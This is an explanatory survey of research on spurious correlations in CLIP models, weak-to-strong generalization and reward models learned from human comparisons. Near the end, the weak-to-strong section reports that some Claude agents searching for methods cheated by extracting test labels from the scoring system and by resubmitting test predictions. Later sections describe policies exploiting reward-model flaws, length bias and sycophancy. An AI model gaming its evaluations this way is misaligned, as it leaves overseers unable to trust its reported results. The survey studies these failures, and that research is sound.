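Most of the altered test sets come from research on the failures of ImageNet-trained networks. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests can miss the spurious features CLIP learns from its own training data. CLIP may also have been trained on some of the test images, although Wen and colleagues cite work in which it remained robust after researchers removed training images similar to those in the tests.

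Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, a test for CLIP. They took animal names from ImageNet's categories and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed unclear or wrongly labeled pictures by hand, including those in which the animal was largely hidden or too small. Then they sorted the rest into 14 types of background, such as snow, grass, water and sky.

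Next, they had a CLIP model choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names for each photograph. The model was a ViT-B/32, a fairly small image network, trained on LAION-400M. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percent between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the hard group. The test has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

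The model recognized 97.62 percent of polar bears on snow but only 70.91 percent on grass. Its accuracy on vultures was 87.76 percent against the sky and 41.84 percent in trees. For dung beetles, it was 56.92 percent on earth and 17.02 percent on a human hand.

The drop also appeared in every other CLIP model tested. In the table, B, L and bigG are network sizes, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into. All accuracies are percentages.

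| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
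| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L classifier | ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop for the B/16 network by only about one point, as one would expect if the larger collection contains the same correlations. Among networks trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.0 points for B/16 to 10.6 for the larger bigG. Stricter filtering of the training data also reduced the drop. Two early chat models built on CLIP's image encoder had drops of 8 and 10 points, but they identified fewer than half of even the easy photographs when choosing among 20 classes.

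Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than most CLIP models between the easy and hard photographs. This reverses the usual ranking, partly because of how Wang and colleagues built the test. They chose the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did worst, so the test reflects that model's idiosyncrasies and chance errors. That model scored 37 percent on the hard photographs, while an ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on the easy ones would be expected to score about 48 percent. The other CLIP models ranged from about level with comparable ImageNet classifiers to about 7 points below them.

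Wang and colleagues deliberately tailored the test to CLIP, so they left the B/32 network and LAION-400M out of their analysis of size and data to avoid this bias. The drops persist in other CLIP models, which shows that they share some of these weaknesses. The test is poor evidence that ImageNet training is better in general, because each kind of model looks worse on a test made from its own failures. ImageNet-A, which was made from the failures of ImageNet models, gives the opposite ranking.

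Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the problem, using the same kind of linear model as Xue and colleagues. If the background almost always matches the animal in training and is a strong enough feature of the image, the model misclassifies at least about half of the pictures in which the background is misleading. When the animal's appearance has a variance of 1, a background signal one and a half times as strong as the animal's is strong enough to cause this.

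In one test, CLIP was fine-tuned on pictures of nine kinds of object, each of which appeared with a particular background colour 80 percent of the time. CLIP's contrastive training was no more robust than ordinary training. Leaving the background colour out of the captions, rather than naming it, made no real difference, although the theory of omitted attributes predicts that it should help.

### How many of the errors come from the background

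A photograph of an animal in an unusual place often differs in other ways. Flamingos against the sky are flying, while flamingos in water are usually standing. If a model does worse on the flying ones, the cause may be the pose rather than the background.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure directly how much the background contributes to CLIP's errors. Their method groups image patches that CLIP represents similarly into regions, such as the animal's body or the grass. It hides one region at a time and records how much the similarity between the image and the class name falls. When CLIP misclassifies an image and the regions that lower the similarity most when hidden lie mainly outside the animal, the method attributes the error to the background.

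On CounterAnimal, a CLIP B/16 model misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.23 percent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26 percent of those on hard ones. These errors affected about 2 percent of all easy photographs and 3 percent of all hard ones, so they account for less than 2 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. About 60 percent of all errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

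This is a serious criticism of using the drop in accuracy to measure reliance on backgrounds, but the new measure probably understates that reliance. The 6 or 7 percent includes errors in which the background suggested a wrong answer, but not errors in which the model lost a background that had helped it. Suppose a model recognizes a polar bear on snow partly by the snow. On grass, it has to rely on the bear alone and mistakes it for a brown bear. Agarwal's method would attribute this error to the bear and count it as a confusion between similar animals, even though the model had needed the snow to get the answer right.

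Agarwal and colleagues built a second test, COVAR, to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place the objects in 20 kinds of setting, from beaches to kitchens. They then changed the size, viewpoint, position and orientation of the objects, which gave 396,000 images. Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of the CLIP B/16 model by an average of 23.78 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The background caused 15.6 percent of the errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to flaws in the edited images rather than to the new backgrounds.

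The researchers tested 18 models from the CLIP family, including versions of SigLIP, which uses a different contrastive loss. Accuracy ranged from 47.9 to 65.2 percent when only the background changed. It fell furthest with new viewpoints, to between 21.8 and 36.7 percent, and with changes in the animal's size, to between 22.1 and 39.3 percent. When the size changed, the background caused between 28 and 51 percent of errors, probably because a small animal gives the network less information. New viewpoints did not cause a similar rise in errors due to the background, so the viewpoint errors seem to have a different cause.

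Larger networks were more accurate, but the background caused about the same share of their errors. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the share was 16.9 percent for the L network and 17.8 percent for bigG. Size seems to reduce errors of all kinds rather than reliance on the background in particular. The smaller drops of large models on CounterAnimal are consistent with this, because any improvement in recognizing the animal itself would also reduce the drop.

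Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on backgrounds, but their figures are mixed. Among four L/14 models tested at the same resolution, the share was 15.7 percent with each of the two filtered collections, 16.9 percent with LAION-2B and 17.1 percent with OpenAI's data. Among B/32 models, it was 23.6 percent with filtered data and 14.0 percent with OpenAI's. CounterAnimal provides stronger evidence for filtering than COVAR does.

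### Taking the background out

CLIP models still represent backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that CLIP's representation of a picture is roughly the sum of its representations of the object and the scene. They pasted objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 pictures, then compared the representation of each picture with the sum of those for the object alone and the scene alone. For B/16 networks, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on class labels and 0.66 for DINOv2, a network trained on images alone.

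These models thus represent a cow on a beach as roughly "cow" plus "beach". If the two parts are nearly separate, averaging the representations of a cow on many backgrounds should leave mostly the cow. Zaazou and Thomas paste each object onto many random backgrounds, average the representations and use the result as a target, called an anchor. They then train the image encoder to map the object to its anchor whatever the background.

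One test of the method used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image showed the bird on its usual background. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's original representations scored 24.5 percent on the worst of the four groups. After the new training, the same kind of classifier scored 91.8 percent. A control model that saw the same birds pasted on random backgrounds, but learned to name them in the ordinary way, reached 71.4 percent. The gain therefore came partly from the random backgrounds and partly from the anchors. On two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, which uses real photographs, the method raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points.

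The effect also carried over to related objects. Training on vehicles helped separate cars from trucks and bicycles from motorbikes, although the training objects included no trucks or motorbikes. Training on as few as 50 different objects gave results within 3 points of training on about 5,000, as long as each object appeared on enough backgrounds.

Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that the method makes the model worse at recognizing backgrounds. It also works only when the spurious feature occupies a different part of the image from the object, so it could not stop a model from using gender as a cue to hair colour. Someone also has to cut out the objects, and so has to decide that the bird, not the lake, is the intended concept. The encoder had learned to represent both from web captions, and a small, carefully made signal was needed to specify which one to keep.

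### Words from one child's point of view

The speech around a small child matches what the child sees even more loosely than a web caption matches its image. A parent may mention a ball that has rolled out of sight, or talk about lunch while the child looks at a cat. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a model could learn from pairing such speech with what the child saw. The recordings came from a camera that one child wore on its head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video gave 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1 percent of the child's waking hours.

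The CVCL model uses contrastive training much as CLIP does, with video frames as the images and the words spoken at the same moment as the captions. Its image encoder had first learned from the child's video frames alone.

In the first test, the model was given a word and chose among four frames from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 concepts such as "ball", "car" and "crib", where guessing would give 25 percent. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7 percent. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7 percent, so the model had learned the words from the loose link between what the child heard and saw. It still reached 58.3 percent when the image encoder started from scratch.

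Hand-labeled frames were much more efficient training data than natural speech. A linear classifier that used the same pretrained image encoder and was trained on thousands of these frames reached 81.6 percent accuracy. With 1 percent of the labels, it reached 65.9 percent, slightly better than CVCL. The researchers estimate that one direct label is as useful as at least seven examples from natural speech.

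The second test used pictures of single objects on a white background, which looked quite unlike the child's home. Accuracy across 64 concepts was 34.7 percent, where chance was again 25 percent. The model was right more than half the time on 16 concepts and above chance on another 42. CLIP scored 99.4 percent, but it had learned from many pictures of this kind. The model's low score is partly due to rare words, since "ball" came up 481 times in the recordings and "kayak" only three times. Some of what the model had learned carried over to new objects and a new setting, but it was far from a set of holistic concepts.

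"Hand" was one of the words the model did worst on. A child's hands are in view for much of the day, but this child's family mostly talked about them while the child was playing with sand. The model learned to connect "hand" with sand, and gave the two words similar representations. More recordings of the same games would strengthen this mistake. Correcting it would take recordings in which people talk about hands in other places, or about sand without mentioning hands.

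## Strong models trained on the answers of weaker ones

A developer can also train a model on labels produced by a less capable model. These labels contain systematic errors, because the weaker model fails more often on some kinds of question than on others. A model that copied the labels perfectly would be only as accurate as the weaker model. Yet strong pretrained models are often more accurate than the weak models whose labels they were trained on, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

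Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know what happens when AI systems produce work that people can't reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Such systems did not exist yet, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

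### Performance gap recovered

The experiment needs three models. The teacher is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels, which then labels new examples. The student is a large model fine-tuned on the teacher's labels. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, shows how well the student could have done and is called the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

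The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would when trained on correct labels. In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image network that classified 56.6 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. The student was a new last layer on top of DINO, a network pretrained on images without any labels. The student scored 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels and 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over its teacher, a PGR of about 42 percent.

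The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. The models answered 22 sets of yes/no questions about texts, named the best move in chess puzzles, and predicted which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, a task called reward modelling.

| Task | PGR from the teacher's labels alone | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
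| Text questions | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% with small gaps in size | Training through intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

The result for reward modelling is the most worrying, because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues could not explain why this result was so much worse than those for the other tasks. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the student had not represented the relevant concept clearly enough.

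In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap. Training two intermediate models in sequence, each on the labels of the one before, improved the results. Some chess students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The PGR doesn't show this failure because it measures improvement over the teacher's accuracy, not over the student's accuracy before fine-tuning.

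### Letting the student overrule its teacher

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, teacher) + α · CE(student, student's own answer).

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the target. The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to a definite yes or no. Training on this loss is the same as training on a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30 percent, the student favours "yes", and α is 0.75. The averaged target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83 percent, so training strengthens the student's answer even though the teacher disagrees.

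The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the teacher's labels dominate while the student is still learning what the task is. The cut-off for rounding also moves so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which prevents the student from drifting towards the same answer for every question.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the text questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels it was trained on. The method helped little when teacher and student were close in size, and it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. This is expected, since a student's confidence is useful only if the student is usually right.

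### Why the student can do better

The usual explanation is that the student learned most of what it needs in pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on the student's internal representations. Classifiers trained with correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's labels, the classifiers, still trained with correct labels, reached 78 percent. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's representations, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found with networks trained on misleading backgrounds.

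When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, sometimes before it had seen every example once. It seems to have learned the broad pattern in the labels first and the teacher's particular mistakes later. On the text questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

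More teacher-labeled data can therefore hurt the student's performance. Burns and colleagues expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments with language models in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's gain over its teacher, even when the student was much larger.

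Perfect imitation assumes that the student is able to reproduce the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A simple case with squared errors shows why. Picture each model as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their outputs. Suppose the models the student could become form a flat plane that contains the correct model, while the teacher lies above the plane. Training on the teacher's outputs moves the student to the point directly below the teacher. The teacher, the student and the correct model then form a right triangle, so

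teacher's error = student's error + disagreement.

If the teacher's squared error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.09, the student's error is 0.16. Training has removed the part of the teacher's error that the student can't represent and kept the rest. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly finds that, in linear regression with many features, the student can filter out a teacher's noise but is still limited by what the teacher is structurally unable to represent.

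### Mistakes that the student copies

A student that can easily represent its teacher's errors should improve little on its teacher. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers trained on representations of science questions. The teachers could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student barely improved on its teachers. When the researchers instead flipped as many labels at random as the teachers had gotten wrong, the student became far more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student roughly matched that teacher's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

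In another experiment, a sentence with the teacher's answer was added to every question, which made copying trivial for the language models. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. A model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would answer, including the mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small language models, so the results may be too optimistic about human supervision.

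A weak teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak teachers by what the student learns from them.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on plain fine-tuning with a biased teacher. In their linear model, η measures how strongly training holds the student close to its original state. The student's expected squared error is at least

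(teacher's bias)² / (1 + η)² + η² (original model's bias)² / (1 + η)².

When η is zero, the student takes on all of the teacher's bias. Raising η reduces how much of that bias the student takes on but preserves more of the student's original bias, and no value of η removes both.

One example is a chatbot that should talk like a pirate. The teacher, Falcon-7B, answered in the right style but named the wrong actor for the role of Billy the Kid in an old film. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on such answers and picked up the teacher's incompetence along with the style. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the fine-tuned model replied in pirate talk and gave no rhymes, although the original GPT-3.5 had listed several.

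Somerstep and colleagues avoid this by having the strong model rewrite the labels before training. They put some of the teacher's answers in its prompt as examples and ask it to answer the remaining questions. GPT-3.5 then kept the pirate voice and named the right actor. The examples only have to convey the style, because the facts come from the stronger model. This works as long as the teacher's mistakes don't look like part of what the examples are meant to show.

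### Spurious correlations in two datasets

In weak-to-strong training, a spurious correlation can enter through the data the teacher learned from or the unlabeled data it labels for the student. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyze how these two sources interact, using the example of cows and camels, where a minority of the animals stand on the wrong background.

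Their model has core features, which describe the animal and determine the label, and group features, which indicate whether the background is typical. The teacher represents each core feature *p* times, once on its own and *p* − 1 times multiplied by a group feature, so animal and background are heavily entangled. The student also mixes them, but uses no more group features than the teacher. Both can represent the correct rule, but they differ in how much the noise in a small labeled dataset affects what they learn.

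Let *t* be the minority's share of the teacher's labeled data, *u* its share of the student's unlabeled data, and *v* its share of the test data. The formulas are simplest when the two models' group features have nothing in common and the teacher labels a very large number of pictures. Up to a common factor, the expected errors are then

- teacher: *p* + (*v* − *t*)² *D*
- student: 1 + (*u* − *t*)² *D*

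where *D* measures how distinct the typical and atypical backgrounds look to the teacher. The common factor is the noise in the original labels multiplied by the number of core features per labeled example.

If *u* equals *t*, the student's second term disappears and the student always beats the teacher. Otherwise the gain shrinks as the squared difference between the two shares grows, and it can become negative. For example, with *p* = 3, *D* = 50 and a balanced test set (*v* = 0.5), a teacher with a minority share of 40 percent has an error of 3.5. A student with the same share has an error of 1, but a student with a share of 10 percent has an error of 5.5, which would stay worse than the teacher's however many more pictures the teacher labeled.

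Balancing the unlabeled data can also increase the student's error. If only 5 percent of the teacher's training pictures were atypical, a student trained on the same share still has an error of 1, while one trained on perfectly balanced pictures has an error of 11.1. This happens because the teacher's errors cancel out on average over the mix of pictures it was trained on. The student can't represent the teacher's group features, so it learns only this average, and the errors no longer cancel out on a different mix.

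When the two models' group features overlap, the gain is smaller, and the best share of minority pictures can differ from the teacher's. The guarantee for matching shares still holds if there are enough teacher-labeled pictures. However, it covers only errors that come from having too few labels, since in this model a teacher with unlimited labeled data would make no mistakes. The theorem doesn't cover the errors of a program that labels animals by the colour of the ground, which would keep mislabeling camels on grass.

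Liu and colleagues tested the theory with pairs drawn from five pretrained image models, training only the last layer of each. They used Waterbirds, BFFHQ (faces, with age and gender correlated), ImageNet-9 (objects correlated with their backgrounds), and a dataset they made of cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their unlabeled data became more balanced. Students whose teacher had learned from the original, skewed data gained on all four datasets if their unlabeled data was equally skewed, but the gain fell as that data became more balanced. Worst-group accuracy followed the same pattern on the three datasets where it could be measured.

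### Retraining on high-confidence examples

A developer often can't match the two shares, because doing so requires knowing which examples belong to the minority. Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep only the unlabeled examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the teacher's labels for those. The retraining uses a generalized cross-entropy loss,

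(1 − P^q) / q,

where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. A larger q weakens the pull of labels that the student finds implausible. With q at 0.5, a label that the student considers 1 percent likely pulls a tenth as hard as it would under the ordinary loss, while one it considers 90 percent likely pulls 95 percent as hard.

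They tried this where the mismatch was greatest, with one dataset balanced and the other as skewed as the original. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The figures below are average improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | – |

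The three failures all had a skewed teacher and balanced unlabeled data, and all involved the same image model, MAE.

With a skewed teacher, selecting confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while returning to the ordinary loss lowered it by 2.4. The selection tends to discard minority examples, such as waterbirds on land, which brings the student's data closer to the teacher's. Group DRO does the opposite and gives such examples extra weight. It assumes that their labels are correct, but here the teacher is most likely to mislabel these examples.

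### Language models in 2026

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also selects examples, but by how reliable the teacher's labels are. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident in, which helped only when the labels were very poor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer is correct. Training this network requires some correctly labeled questions, but they can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, they trained it on one multiple-choice benchmark and used it to filter the teacher's answers on five others. About 98 percent of the answers it kept were correct.

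The table gives average accuracy on those five benchmarks for the largest student in each of two model families.

| Student | Teacher | Student before training | Random teacher labels | Filtered teacher labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The filtered labels were almost as good as correct ones. The table also shows how much the PGR can overstate the benefit of training. The Qwen student would have a PGR of 78 percent before any training because it starts far ahead of its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. On this scale, training on random teacher labels achieved 87 percent of the possible improvement for Qwen but only 12 percent for OLMo. The filter works less well when the format of the task changes, for example from multiple-choice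 questions to chess, so it still requires correct labels for a similar task.

*Allspark* (2026) describes several other recent methods that transfer only the change a weak model underwent in training, instead of having the strong model copy its answers. One computes how much training raised or lowered the weak model's score for each possible next word, and adds this difference to the strong model's scores. This cancels out mistakes that the weak model made equally before and after training, but not mistakes it learned during training.

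Anthropic has used AI agents to search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a teacher of half a billion parameters with a student of 4 billion to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

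That figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well. Some also cheated, for example by extracting test labels from the scoring system, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

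The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and combines this with the strong model's probability for each answer. Suppose the teacher's label is "no" on a kind of question where its labels are right 70 percent of the time. If the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent, the combined probability of "yes" is 63 percent, and the label changes. If the strong model gives "yes" only 52 percent, the combined probability is 32 percent, and the label stays. Wen and colleagues report that, on the production data, Sonnet's base model favored one answer over another too weakly to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of prompting the model, such as having it reason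 before answering, would draw out more of its knowledge.

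## Reward models learned from sparse human comparisons

Strong models gained least from weak teachers on the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers a person prefers. Developers use the same task to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to score outputs as people would, and train another model, the policy, to earn high scores. People judge only a small share of the policy's outputs, so the reward model has to generalize from those judgments to the rest.

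### From a comparison to a reward

The reward model gives each output a score r. Its training assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The 0.8 difference means the model predicts a 69 percent probability that a person will prefer A. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training lowers A's score and raises B's, with a gradient on each score a bit more than twice as large as when the person chooses A (0.69 versus 0.31).

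When a person prefers answer B to answer A, they don't say why. B may be more accurate, longer or friendlier, and training teaches the reward model to reward whichever of these properties it can detect. Separating them requires other comparisons in which the accurate answer is shorter or less friendly.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, using the reward model's scores as rewards. For chatbots, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. They measure this distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score.

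### The backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A backflip is easy to recognize, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. One of the researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

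So little feedback was enough because the comparisons only had to show what counted as better. The robot learned how to move through trial and error in the simulator, where practice is easy to get, and the reward model scored all of that practice. Across the main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environments. The reward model also learned much more per comparison from clips than from single frames.

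The timing of the comparisons mattered too. People kept judging the robot's latest attempts, so they could correct the reward model when the policy began to exploit a flaw in it. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

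### Accurate reward models that teach the wrong behaviour

A reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still be a poor reward for training a policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons for each task, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

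| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Both fall until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past it, so the policy received more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy learned to spin the arm.

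The reward models scored the failed policies higher than the successful ones, so reinforcement learning had succeeded in optimizing the learned reward. The held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem because they showed the same kinds of movement as the training data. Unlike training an image classifier, training a policy involves searching for whatever behavior scores well, so the training itself creates the distribution shift.

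Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed. The scratching policy improved drastically once the reward model received an input that explicitly indicated whether a scratch had succeeded.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Longer answers are often more informative, so length is a plausible proxy for quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and artificially generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

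On WebGPT, RLHF increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. With length held similar, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the formula did slightly better than the reward model. The judges may have favoured long answers, but picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48 percent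 of the time, so length-based training must also have changed the answers in other ways.

The data had a fairly small bias toward longer answers, which were preferred in 55.7 percent of WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models remained unsure about most comparisons and made confident predictions mainly where length was a clear cue, including when that cue favored the wrong answer. As with the image networks that relied on the background, an easy feature had more influence than its reliability justified.

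Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, the policy's answers became shorter than the original model's, and judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

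### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. A model is called sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this behaviour in 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. A statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3 percent accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

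Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Another experiment used prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a plain correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who stated the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so persuasive writing probably misled them more than flattery did.

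Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but optimizing against the same reward model with best-of-n sampling reduced others. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

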